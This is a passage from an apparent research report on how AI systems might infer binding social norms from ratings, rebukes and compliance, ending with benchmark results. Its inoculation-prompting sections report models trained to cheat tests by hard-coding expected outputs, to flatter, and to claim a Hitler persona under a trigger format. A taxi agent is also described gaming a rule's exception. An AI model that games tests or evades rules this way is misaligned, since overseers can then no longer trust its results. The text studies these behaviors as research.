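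A large difference in reward doesn't show a strong duty either. If 95% of raters prefer a driver who lets another car merge over one who doesn't, the reward for letting it merge is 2.94 units higher. That is more than the table's 1.73 units for keeping to 30, even though letting a car merge is a courtesy and the speed limit is a rule.

### Judging facts and judging violations

Small changes in a question can alter the answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules for dogs and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. The pet code, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, the researchers selected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people in each of two groups label every one. They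 recruited 3,373 people online, including a third group.

The first group answered factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, without ever seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation if a labeler found any of the three features. The second group read the code, said whether the dog violated it and then gave their reasons. The two procedures should logically give the same result, because a dog violates the code exactly when it has any of the features.

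But in all four settings, the factual answers implied more violations than people found when they judged violations directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The gap was widest in doubtful cases. Among the meals on which the first group disagreed most, 63% received significantly different labels from the two groups.

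Balagopalan and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference. A third group answered the factual questions after learning what the labels were for, such as finding dogs that would suit small indoor spaces, but their answers still differed from the direct judgments. Neither asking about compliance instead of violation nor asking for the reasons first made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations, because a wrong accusation is more likely to harm someone than a wrong description.

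Balagopalan and colleagues found the same gap in machines. They trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested how well the classifiers predicted people's direct judgments of violations. Those trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly classified more items as violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. The loss may be smaller elsewhere, because the models were small by today's standards and the researchers deliberately chose images and comments in which a prohibited feature was at least arguable.

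The experiment shows that engineers can't safely infer judgments about rules from answers to a different question, even when the logic seems sound. It doesn't measure a sense of obligation, because the second group applied a code they were given, and a labeler can correctly say that a skirt violates a dress code she finds ridiculous. The first group didn't report what most people do either, although the researchers call that group's labels "descriptive".

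Later work examines the problem in language models. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small model trained to label online content under contradictory policies, so the same post could violate one policy and be acceptable under another. The model could succeed only by applying the written policy, since a general sense of what looks offensive would give the same answer both times. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that language models' judgments of violations depend on a rule's purpose as well as its wording, as people's do. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) found that six language models differ considerably in how far they separate who is likely to be chosen from who should be. The last two studies test the models' own answers and don't repeat the comparison between two groups of human labelers.

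### Paying people to predict one another

Raters may also excuse a wrong because they commit it themselves. The economists Rustichini and Villeval asked people to judge the fairness of moves in money games before and after playing, as Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton recount in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2014). People who had violated their own earlier judgments tended to adjust the later ones to fit what they had done. A driver who goes at 36 every morning might do the same when she answers a survey about speeding. If she calls 36 acceptable, she may hold a higher limit binding, or she may just be excusing herself.

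Erkut and colleagues took their method from Krupka and Weber (2013), who found a way to ask about a group's norms while giving people little reason to report their own opinions. Krupka and Weber had 199 people read about someone who decides how to divide $10 with a stranger, then rate every possible division on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers then picked one division at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to anyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money is therefore most likely to earn the bonus by giving the rating she expects to be most common. Krupka and Weber assume that a shared norm, if there is one, helps people converge on the same answer.

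They converted the ratings to numbers from −1 to 1. In one version of the story, the person starts with all $10 and may give some to a stranger. In the other, both start with $5 and the person may take some of the stranger's money. Leaving the person with $8 and the stranger with $2 scored −0.44 when the person gave $2, but −0.67 when the person took $3. A reward function that depended only on the final amounts could not represent this difference.

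Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict how other people would divide real money. They estimated that people would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately. Their model adds the value of the money to a score for appropriateness, much as the speeding example splits a reward into a gain and a deduction for breaking the norm. They could separate the two because they had already measured the norm by asking people who were not making the choice.

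The method also seems to discourage self-serving answers. Erkut and colleagues collected ratings from 114 students in Maastricht. Some had just divided €10 in a game, some had been the recipients, and the rest had only read about the game. The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but with only 38 people in each, the experiment could have missed a modest bias.

Calling an action appropriate is still not quite the same as calling it obligatory. Erkut and colleagues' instructions bring the two closer by describing an inappropriate action as one that might make someone else angry, which is a kind of sanction. But the scale has no neutral answer, because Krupka and Weber worried that people would converge on the middle whatever the norm was. Raters would therefore probably call it very appropriate both for the office worker to park under her tree and for a driver to keep to the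 speed limit. To tell the habit from the rule, a questioner has to ask how appropriate it is to park elsewhere or to drive at 36.

Paying people to match others' answers also rewards them for repeating a common view that most of them privately reject. Drivers might converge on 30 just because it is on the sign.

### Different norms for machines

The answer may also depend on who is acting. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) used Krupka and Weber's method to test whether people apply the same norms to a person and to a language model acting for that person. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated ways of dividing £10. Half read that a person had made the decision, and half that the person had delegated it to a language model.

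Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But in eight of eleven cases, participants rated the same division significantly less appropriate when it came from a language model. The largest drop, for giving the other person £4, was 0.21, about a third of the distance between neighboring answers on the scale. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this as a shift in what people expect of machines. Some of the drop may instead reflect disapproval of the delegation itself, because the rating of an equal split fell by almost as much, 0.20.

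In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject an offer when rejection would leave both sides with nothing. They found it no less appropriate for a language model to reject a person's offer than for another person to reject it. But when an offer gave the other side more than half, they found rejecting it more acceptable if a language model had made the offer than if a person had. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a machine to be too generous with its user's money.

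These differences are small and come from two simple games in two rich countries. They are still a problem for any machine that learns norms from ratings of human conduct, because people may hold the machine to a somewhat different standard than they hold people to.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy people's preferences at all. People form preferences from their values, norms and reasons, and revise them as they learn or as circumstances change. Someone who lives under oppression may come to want very little, and someone who is angry may want to hurt people. It is therefore often unclear which of a person's preferences an AI system should satisfy, and there are some that it should not.

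Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each system follow the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the user wants, respects the user's values and may refuse to harm others. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect this approach to be more practical, because a system that follows norms has to learn a limited set of constraints instead of everybody's preferences.

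Their argument also applies to pooling answers. Engineers usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many raters, so a majority can outvote the people a rule protects. If most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their answers probably won't avoid those tropes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people a harm affects most directly, or giving copyright holders a veto over copying. They don't mention international law, where lawyers pay particular attention to specially affected states for a similar reason.

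Kolt and colleagues also object to training AI systems to satisfy individual users' revealed preferences and are equally critical of policies that companies write for themselves. They would make compliance with law a minimum standard, because in a democracy legislators and courts answer to the public.

Role norms are hardest to find when the role is new, as with AI assistants, because there is no long-standing practice from which to infer what the role requires. When the parties cannot agree on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use those the parties would hypothetically agree to. That may be a sensible way to decide how a machine ought to behave, but people can agree to a standard without yet holding it binding, like the drivers who would welcome a limit of 20 outside the school.

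### Asking about obligation

A defender of preference learning can accept most of this criticism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that human feedback already works better than its name suggests. Raters usually apply a standard, such as harmlessness, and the machine learns that standard from their preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require questions about taste, so engineers can ask raters about obligation instead.

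*Venire* (2024), a paper on a system that helps volunteers moderate online communities, did something close to this. It asked raters whether a comment violated a specific rule against rudeness and hostility and, for some comments, whether the other raters would largely agree. The first answer is a judgment about a rule, and the second is a prediction of other people's judgments. On our road, a survey could ask at what speed a driver starts to do something wrong, whether the neighbors would agree, and whether the rater would criticize a friend for driving that fast.

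Asking raters what people are obliged to do seems a good answer to the complaint that preferences measure only taste. Lawyers ask much the same thing when they look for whether a practice is accepted as law, and asking raters addresses it more directly than any record of conduct. But raters give up nothing by endorsing a strict rule, and they may not follow it themselves. Their answers are therefore more convincing when they also apologize for breaking the rule, complain when others break it, or follow it without enforcement, for example by slowing down when no police officer is in sight.

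Engineers also have to keep these answers separate from answers about what people like. If they add the two scores together, a large enough gain outweighs any duty. For example, a machine that gets 1.73 units for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for arriving early will speed.

A questioner also has to suspect a rule before asking about it. Nobody who has only eaten in ordinary restaurants would think to ask about peanut shells in a survey. The child at the steakhouse knew to ask about them because another kid had just thrown some on the floor.

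## Can a learner infer the norm separately from what people want?

Norm inference means estimating which rules a group holds binding, separately from what its members want. One attraction is that a machine that observes how people react to one another might find a rule nobody told it to look for, whereas someone writing a survey can ask only about rules she already suspects. Norm inference can work even where most people break the rule, provided the machine has a reasonable estimate of how often people would object if there were no rule.

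Tan and Ong represent the norm as a variable separate from people's desires. In their model, an actor can comply with a possible norm or break it, and a judge who sees her break it can rebuke her or say nothing. Their desires also affect what they do. The actor may just feel like returning her cafeteria tray, and the judge may just like a tidy room. But the norm, if there is one, influences both of them, so an observer can learn about it by pooling observations of many people, even though she can infer little about one stranger's desires from another's.

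Tan and Ong compared several versions of the model because it isn't obvious how people think norms work. In some versions, a norm changed what people do, what they want, or both. Others left out either the norm or the desires.

Tan and Ong tested these versions on 200 Americans recruited online, who each read two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who is watching, can ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up. Some participants estimated the model's inputs, such as how likely someone is to litter if they want to and there is a norm against it. About 50 others per story estimated its outputs, such as how likely it is that the norm exists, given that Avery littered. Tan and Ong then calculated the outputs from the estimated inputs and compared them with the participants'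 estimates of the outputs.

In both stories, participants thought the norm less likely after a violation and more likely again after a rebuke. The versions differed in how closely they matched the participants' average estimates (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match):

| Version of the model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norm affects desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norm affects actions only | 0.974 | 0.887 |
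| Norm affects desires only | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires but no norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm but no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favor the version in which a norm affects both desires and actions. It did best for littering. Participants' direct answers also support it, since they thought that a norm changes what people want and also what people do when their wants stay the same. But for trays, it did worse than both main alternatives and no better than the version with no norm. Tan and Ong suspect that participants disagreed too much about how norms work for the averages to show which version is right. Littering may also be the clearer case because the norm there usually opposes what people feel like doing.

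The experiment is about how people reason, so it doesn't show that their conclusions are right. It also used familiar norms, and many participants were sure of them before anyone in the story acted. Tan and Ong recommend repeating it in a setting so unfamiliar that participants have no idea what the norms are.

### From speeds and rebukes to a probability

A machine at the roadside could reason in the same way. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether drivers hold a limit of 30 mph binding, then watches ten drivers, of whom eight speed. A driver has a 0.7 chance of speeding if the norm exists and a 0.9 chance if it doesn't. Each speeding driver multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.7/0.9, and each driver who obeys multiplies them by 0.3/0.1:

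odds = (0.7/0.9)^8 × (0.3/0.1)^2 ≈ 1.21

This corresponds to a probability of 1.21/2.21, or 0.55, so the machine has learned very little from the drivers' speeds.

It then looks at what followed each of the eight violations. If the norm exists, somebody rebukes a speeding driver 40% of the time. If it doesn't, somebody still rebukes the driver 5% of the time, because some people shout at cars regardless. Each rebuke therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.4/0.05, or eight, and each violation without a rebuke multiplies them by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63.

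| Reactions to the eight violations | Probability that the norm exists |
|---|---|
| Not observed | 0.55 |
| Three rebukes | 0.98 |
| Two rebukes | 0.83 |
| One rebuke | 0.28 |
| No rebukes | 0.03 |
| No rebukes, and people dare not react | 0.53 |

In the last row, people are so afraid of the drivers that they rebuke only 6% of violations even if the norm exists. The rate without the norm stays at 5%, on the assumption that fear doesn't deter people who would rebuke drivers even without a norm. Silence is then almost equally likely with and without the norm, so it barely changes the odds.

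All the numbers are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if, once we know whether the norm exists, one driver's choice doesn't influence another's and one rebuke doesn't make the next more or less likely. In reality, drivers copy the car in front and residents copy their neighbors. Suppose one resident saw three of the speeding cars and shouted at all three, and nobody saw the other five. If she either always objects or never does, her three rebukes count as one observation, and the probability is 0.91 rather than 0.98. The calculation also assumes the norm exists for everybody or for nobody, so it can't represent a town where half the drivers hold the limit binding.

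The result from speeds alone is also sensitive to how often drivers without the norm are assumed to speed. With 80 speeding drivers out of 100, the same formula gives 0.87 if that rate is 90%, but the answer drops back to 0.50 if it is 88%. More data alone is therefore not enough. Nobody can observe this rate on the road, because it describes how people would drive under a different norm. Tan and Ong got their figures by asking people, which is reasonable for modeling what people infer but may not be accurate enough for inferring the norm itself.

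Inferring a norm from rebukes is less sensitive to error, but it still requires an estimate of how often people would object without the norm. If people would object to 20% of speeding cars anyway because of the noise, three rebukes for eight speeding cars give a probability of only 0.70 that the norm exists.

### Learning rules from compliance

When nearly everyone obeys a rule, a machine may go a long time without observing a rebuke. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) presents an algorithm for this situation. It infers each agent's goal, generates all the other ways to reach it, and records which options the agent passed up. If travelers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, going through London may be prohibited. Anything they all do along the way may be obligatory.

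This method resembles Scobee and Sastry's constraint inference, and its basic version has the same weakness. A single trip through London permanently rules out the prohibition. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore propose an extension that counts evidence for and against each possible norm and keeps the norm if the ratio of supporting to opposing evidence exceeds a threshold.

The extension tolerates violations, but it can't distinguish a widely broken rule from a habit. On our road, 20 drivers in 100 keep to 30, so the obligation to keep to 30 has a ratio of 20/80, or 0.25. The office worker who parks under her tree on 95 mornings out of 100 has a ratio of 95/5, or 19. Any threshold low enough to admit the speed limit would also classify her parking as a duty. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that some of the obligations their method finds may be mere conventions, which people follow because they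 have no alternative or because it suits them. They also leave out duties that arise only after a violation, such as paying compensation. That omission would matter to international lawyers, because a state that pays compensation usually accepts that it broke a rule.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) uses probabilities instead of a threshold. Its learner assumes that other agents pursue their own interests but share a set of norms and mostly comply with them. When an agent gives up something it would otherwise want, norms that would explain the sacrifice become more probable. A violation makes a norm less probable without ruling it out, because the learner assumes that agents choose better options exponentially more often, but not always.

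Oldenburg and Tan tested this in a simulated orchard. Agents eat apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five rules. One required a cleaner to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty, and another required a farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. A newcomer with a list of 68 possible rules learned most of the real ones by watching these agents for 300 steps, whereas systems that learn by trial and error can need millions of steps.

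The newcomer also learned many rules that didn't exist. By the end, it had adopted 83% of the five real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it had adopted were real, which is roughly four real rules and nine false ones. With more watching, it found more of the real rules, but a larger share of the rules it adopted were false. A quarter of the way through, it had found only 25% of the real rules, but 47% of the rules it had adopted were real.

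The newcomer inferred some false rules from its surroundings. Because the cleaner never let the river get more than 55% dirty, the agents never walked about when it was dirtier than that, and the newcomer concluded that doing so was forbidden. Other false rules overlapped with real ones. To save computation, the newcomer updated its belief in each rule separately, so evidence for one rule also counted in favor of similar rules. A machine that did this on a road where everyone kept to 30 would conclude that there were also limits of 40 and 50, because drivers who keep to 30 also obey those limits.

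The newcomer made the opposite mistake with the rule that the farmer must pay the cleaner. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so after 300 steps the newcomer gave this rule a probability of only 0.4. Oldenburg and Tan write that a better learner would distinguish failing to comply from having no rule to comply with. People do this easily, and would conclude from seeing the farmer run after the cleaner with apples that he owes the cleaner payment.

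The agents in this experiment never rebuked one another, so the newcomer could learn only from their conduct. Oldenburg and Tan note that sanctions would give a learner both evidence of a norm and a reason to comply. Their definition of a norm also requires people to follow it some minimum share of the time. A designer would have to set this minimum at 20% or lower to count the speed limit as a norm on our road.

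In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no experienced agents to copy. Each learner assumed that the others were following shared norms, and tried out norms it thought might exist. The three came to agree on a set of rules, many of which served no purpose. The learners were all mistaken at first, and their mistakes produced the rules they had assumed, which is relevant to the puzzle of how a custom can begin if the first states to follow it are mistaken about being bound. The result is also a reason for caution about putting many such machines on the same road, since they could take one another's driving as evidence of a rule that no person recognizes.

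### Learning rules from sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn mainly from who punishes whom. In one simulated game, the agents plant berries in three colors. Berries of each color grow faster the more of that color there are, so the group does best if everyone plants the same color. But planting takes time that an agent could use for eating. Agents can zap one another with a beam, and all of them receive a record of every zap.

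Each agent trains a neural network on this record to predict whether the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when its network predicts disapproval and a penalty for zapping otherwise. Groups of these agents agreed on a color more often, and gathered more reward, than groups without the network. But some groups settled on blue berries, which nobody preferred, even though half the agents preferred red and half preferred green.

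This method could handle the road where 80% of drivers speed. In training, Vinitsky and colleagues give the punished and unpunished encounters equal total weight, so the network should class conduct as disapproved if it makes up a larger share of the punished encounters than of the unpunished ones. In the example with ten drivers and three rebukes, all three rebuked drivers were speeding, as were five of the other seven. An accurate network would therefore class speeding as disapproved, even though most drivers speed and most speeders aren't rebuked.

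The method depends on the machine correctly identifying sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a driver may honk to admonish somebody or to warn them of danger. Zapping is similarly ambiguous among their agents, since an agent may zap a rival to punish it or to get at a berry. If people honk at learner drivers out of impatience, a network trained on honks could learn to classify driving with a learner's plate as wrong.

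The agents also treat silence as approval, so an agent that could zap another and doesn't is recorded as approving. In Vinitsky and colleagues' example, every moment you are within earshot of another car and don't honk counts as approving of how it drives. A lawyer would ask whether the conduct called for a reaction and whether the silent party was able to react. Vinitsky and colleagues partly address the second question by recording approval only when the other agent is within range, but they don't ask whether the silent agent had any reason to object.

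When the networks kept learning throughout the game, the group's rewards rose quickly and then declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest this may be because agents stop doing whatever gets them zapped, so the networks see no more examples of it and forget that it was wrong. Judges had the same difficulty in the *Lotus* case, where compliance left almost nothing to observe. Vinitsky and colleagues solved the problem in the game by stopping the networks from learning after a while. That preserves the old rule, but it would also keep the networks from learning that the group had changed its mind.

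### Rules with exceptions

A machine that knows only that speeding is forbidden will wrongly record a violation when an ambulance speeds to an emergency. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) represents such exceptions as arguments. Its example is a simulated taxi that learns from rewards, with advisers representing the taxi company and the police. The company may argue that the ban on speeding does not apply because the taxi is late, and the police may reply that lateness is no excuse in the city. A program works out which arguments hold up against the others and records a violation only if the ban still applies.

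The taxi keeps one score for expected reward and another for expected violations. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the most rewarding of them, so no reward can make up for an extra expected violation. In the basic test, the taxi learned to commit no violations and still earned 77 of a possible 79 points. Alcaraz also offers a more lenient version that accepts a set number of violations. In that version, the taxi took a shortcut across the pavement.

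In a variant of the test with no penalty for waiting, the taxi learned to get around the rule by waiting until evening to pick anyone up, because a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late and may speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. States can do something similar by provoking an attack so that they can claim self-defense. A record of violations alone would not reveal such avoidance.

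The designer supplies the ban on speeding, so the taxi doesn't infer it. Alcaraz's separate algorithm does learn from data, but it looks for exceptions to rules that somebody has already identified. He also argues that an earlier method, which used inverse reinforcement learning to extract obligations from behavior, can't distinguish a norm from a convenience. For example, someone who takes the elevator to the tenth floor isn't obeying a rule against using the stairs.

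### Which legal evidence do these models use?

None of these systems builds on international law, and the following comparison is this report's own. It covers general practice and the five signs that help lawyers tell a breach from a new rule. In each case, the machine would need to estimate how often people do something when the norm exists and when it doesn't.

| Legal evidence | What the machine would need to estimate | Has anyone built it? |
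|---|---|---|
| General practice | How often people comply | Yes: Tan and Ong, Oldenburg and Tan, Oren and Meneguzzi |
| Protest | How often witnesses object | Yes: Tan and Ong, Vinitsky and colleagues |
| Acquiescence | How often witnesses who could object stay silent | Partly: the same two count silence as evidence but make no allowance for fear |
| Excuse | How often violators justify themselves | Not in these systems; Alcaraz models exceptions but doesn't treat excuses as evidence of a rule |
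| Concealment | How often violators hide what they do | Not in these systems |
| Open claim of right | How often violators say they are entitled to act as they do | Not in these systems |

The missing signs would be easy to add in principle. Suppose 2% of speeding drivers openly claim there is no limit when drivers hold a limit binding, and 30% claim this when drivers don't. One such claim divides the odds that they hold a limit binding by 15. After three rebukes in eight, it would lower the probability from 0.98 to about 0.8.

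In practice, the signs are not independent. People usually make excuses after a rebuke, so the machine has to estimate how often drivers excuse themselves once somebody has objected, and whether that person could fine them. Concealment also removes evidence, because drivers who slow down wherever residents can see them will rarely be rebuked. A machine that counted the lack of rebukes as acceptance of speeding would conclude the opposite of what the concealment suggests.

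The machine would need to make a similar correction when nobody objects to a violation. In Tan and Ong's stories, the judge has seen the violation and can easily speak up, so it makes sense for silence to count against the norm. On a real road, the machine would have to estimate for each violation whether anyone noticed it, cared about it and felt free to object. If nobody saw it, the lack of a rebuke should not change the odds that the norm exists. Fear is harder to account for, because people who are afraid to object can look the same as people who don't care. The machine might learn more from people who have little to fear, such as a driver's own passengers.

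Unlike the legal test, these models also don't separate practice from acceptance. They combine both kinds of evidence in one probability, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, as on Kirgis's sliding scale. With the numbers above, ten drivers in a row who keep to 30 would raise the probability of a norm above 0.9999, even if no one ever objected to anything. This result depends on the assumption that only 10% of drivers would keep to 30 without a norm. For red carpets the corresponding figure would be close to 100%, but a machine that doesn't already know about courtesy can't get that figure from a record of state visits. It would be safer to report the rate of compliance separately from a probability based on reactions alone. On our road this would give 20% and 0.98, which shows that people break the rule but seem to hold it binding.

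As with inverse reinforcement learning, even a perfect estimate would not show whether people comply out of obligation or fear. Tan and Ong's model would fit a town where neighbors scolded each other to avoid trouble with a gang just as well as a town that accepted the gang's rules.

### Labeling bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting, a technique for training language models, marks bad behavior in the training data, much as lawyers mark violations as breaches. Developers often train a model further on sample requests and answers, and the model tends to pick up any bad behavior in the answers. With inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the bad behavior to the training requests, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

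Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on programming problems in which every sample solution cheated by returning the value the visible test expected without solving the problem. The model learned to cheat. When the researchers added an instruction to the training prompts to write code that passed only the visible test, the resulting model cheated less and solved more problems. With two of the four wordings they tried, it solved more problems than before the training. They got broadly similar results with flattery, abusive replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

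Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently found the same effect. (This is Daniel Tan, not the Tan who modeled norms.) Their simplest experiment comes closest to marking breaches. They trained a model on math answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and it then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the requests with Spanish answers, the model reliably answered in French. On our road, this would mean labeling only the trips above 30, so that the machine learned its unlabeled driving from the 20% who obey.

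Tan and colleagues suggest that the label works because it makes the bad behavior less surprising. Training changes a model more when the sample answer differs from what the model would have produced. If the request already asks for Spanish, training on a Spanish answer does less to make the model speak Spanish in general. In line with this, a prompt with similar wording that didn't mention the bad behavior gave no protection.

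The resemblance to a breach is partial. In both cases, somebody has to identify the conduct as bad beforehand, and somebody keeps it from counting as evidence of how one should behave in general. Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation that a developer who doesn't know about a bad behavior can't write an instruction that asks for it. But developers don't need to label individual examples, because they can add the same instruction to all of them. Adding it to clean data did not significantly harm the model's performance on the tasks.

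However, the label means nearly the opposite. A breach is an act that the person had no right to do, whereas an inoculation prompt presents the act as requested. A closer legal parallel is *North Sea Continental Shelf*, where the Court discounted boundaries drawn by parties to the Geneva convention because the convention already explained them. The instruction similarly explains the cheating, so the cheating reveals less about how the model should behave when nobody asks for it. But the instruction doesn't teach the model that cheating is wrong. A rule that people hold binding usually still applies when somebody asks them to break it, yet inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked more willing to misbehave on request.

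The bad behavior can also return without a request. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in the format used for those answers. Models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did when tested without an instruction. But the original instruction brought the claim back nearly every time, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often did too. Models trained this way have learned to react partly to the form of an instruction, regardless of whether it permits or forbids the behavior.

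Results vary with the model and the type of training. Dubiński and colleagues found that the problem was smaller, though it didn't always disappear, when models learned from answers they had produced themselves. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried an invented word as the label instead of an ordinary instruction. The paper reports that telling the model it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word, still raised its rate of misbehavior from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions similar to its training.

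In reinforcement learning, where a model practices a task for reward, the evidence is mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models cheated almost every time during training but almost never after the instruction was removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites other work in which inoculation only partly protected against such cheating. It also cites a finding that part of the benefit comes from using any fixed prompt in training. If so, the model partly learns to treat training as a special case, whatever the prompt means. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much less well than relevant ones, so the meaning probably matters too.

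*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a variant in which developers attach the usual instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted behavior. They give the clean examples a variety of other prompts, including some that instead forbid the behavior, so the model can learn to associate those prompts with good conduct. This is more like a record that separates breaches from compliance, but a developer has to sort the examples first, which requires already knowing the norm, such as the speed limit on a road without readable signs.

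## How well do people and current AI systems tell rules from habits?

People often mistake a common practice for a rule, and young children do so after seeing an action once. Language models also often add rules that nobody enforces. In a recent test, the best model found and obeyed an unfamiliar rule in only 55% of trials.

### Children who see rules everywhere

Schmidt (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, calls three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists". The children watched an adult do something without any sign, in words or behavior, that it had to be done that way. They still inferred a rule, and some enforced it when someone else acted differently. A three-year-old who saw the office worker park under her tree might well scold the visitor who took the spot.

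Older children do something similar with groups. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Steven Roberts and his colleagues told participants what two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, typically did. Participants then judged a Hibble who, for example, played with the Glerks' usual toys. Children between 4 and 13 thought it was bad for the Hibble to depart from its group's habit. This tendency weakened with age, and adults did not share it.

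Psychologists have studied the copying more than the judgments. In a typical experiment, an adult gets a reward out of a box but adds a needless step, such as tapping the lid first. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) report that most children copy the needless step and often criticize a puppet that leaves it out. Copying behavior that neither the task nor any enforced rule requires is called over-imitation. The criticism is better evidence that children see a rule than the copying is. A child who tapped the lid only because she thought it opened the box would have little reason to criticize a puppet that got the reward without tapping.

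But children don't copy everything. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others in which preschoolers copied fewer needless actions when copying had a downside for them. In a study that varied how many people performed a needless step, 4- to 6-year-olds did not simply follow a majority that performed it. The effect of a downside depends on what children think they are doing. Zhao (2023) found that children given the goal of building a tower copied the demonstrated actions closely, even though they lost marshmallows by doing so.

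Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, found that children also follow rules more readily than preferences when somebody tells them which is which. Their difficulty seems to be working out from behavior alone whether there is a rule.

### Adults also learn "ought" from "is"

Adults judge behavior partly by how common it is, even if they may not mind which toys a Hibble plays with. Björn Lindström and his colleagues call this the "common is moral" heuristic. In their experiments, people judged both selfish and generous conduct more favorably when it was common than when it was rare. Lindström suggests this could explain why moral attitudes change over time, according to Karolinska Institutet (2017), a Swedish medical university involved in the research.

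In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea more directly. In six studies with 2,671 participants, they described behaviors as common or uncommon and asked participants what people approve of, what is moral and what they would do themselves. Participants revised their beliefs about approval and morality to match how common the behaviors were said to be.

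The first revision is often reasonable, since people usually do what their group approves of. The second is harder to defend.

Tworek and Cimpian's explanation, based on five studies with 629 children and adults, is that people tend to explain a regularity by something inherent in the things involved. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, they are more likely to think of the roses' beauty than of outside causes such as florists' advertising, and so they conclude that giving roses is good. Similarly, someone who assumes that drivers go at 36 because the road suits that speed will conclude that 36 is the proper speed. That conclusion doesn't follow if the drivers go at 36 because they are late for work.

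A practice can influence people even when they know it is wrong. Robert Cialdini, whose littering experiment separated what people do from what they approve of, tested signs in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors steal pieces of fossilized wood. His team left marked pieces along the paths and counted how many disappeared. One sign told visitors that many people before them had taken wood and changed the forest. Another asked them not to take any. Visitors who saw the first sign stole 7.92% of the marked pieces, and those who saw the second stole 1.67%.

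The first sign was meant to discourage theft, and nobody who read it could have thought the park allowed taking wood. As in the littering experiment, people's behavior changed even though the rule did not.

When adults have better evidence than frequency, they use it. A rebuke made Tan and Ong's participants more confident that a norm existed, even though the rebuke followed a violation.

### A hidden rule in a simulated café

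Li and colleagues built NormGym, a simulated community that tests whether an AI system can discover unstated rules. They wrote 50 arbitrary norms so that a model could not succeed by remembering ordinary manners. One norm forbids leaving by the left door, another allows people to move only on even-numbered turns, and a third requires customers to queue in a zigzag. Some norms depend on the color of a character's shirt.

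The model controls a newcomer in a café drawn on a grid. For 200 steps, the newcomer runs errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, among characters that follow a script. Whenever someone breaks the norm, a red X marks that character for one step. At least one character ignores the norm, so the newcomer can usually see violations. It keeps a written guess at the norm and carries its last guess into new trials, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes both errands without breaking the norm.

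| Newcomer | Success in the same café | Success in a new building | Errands completed in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
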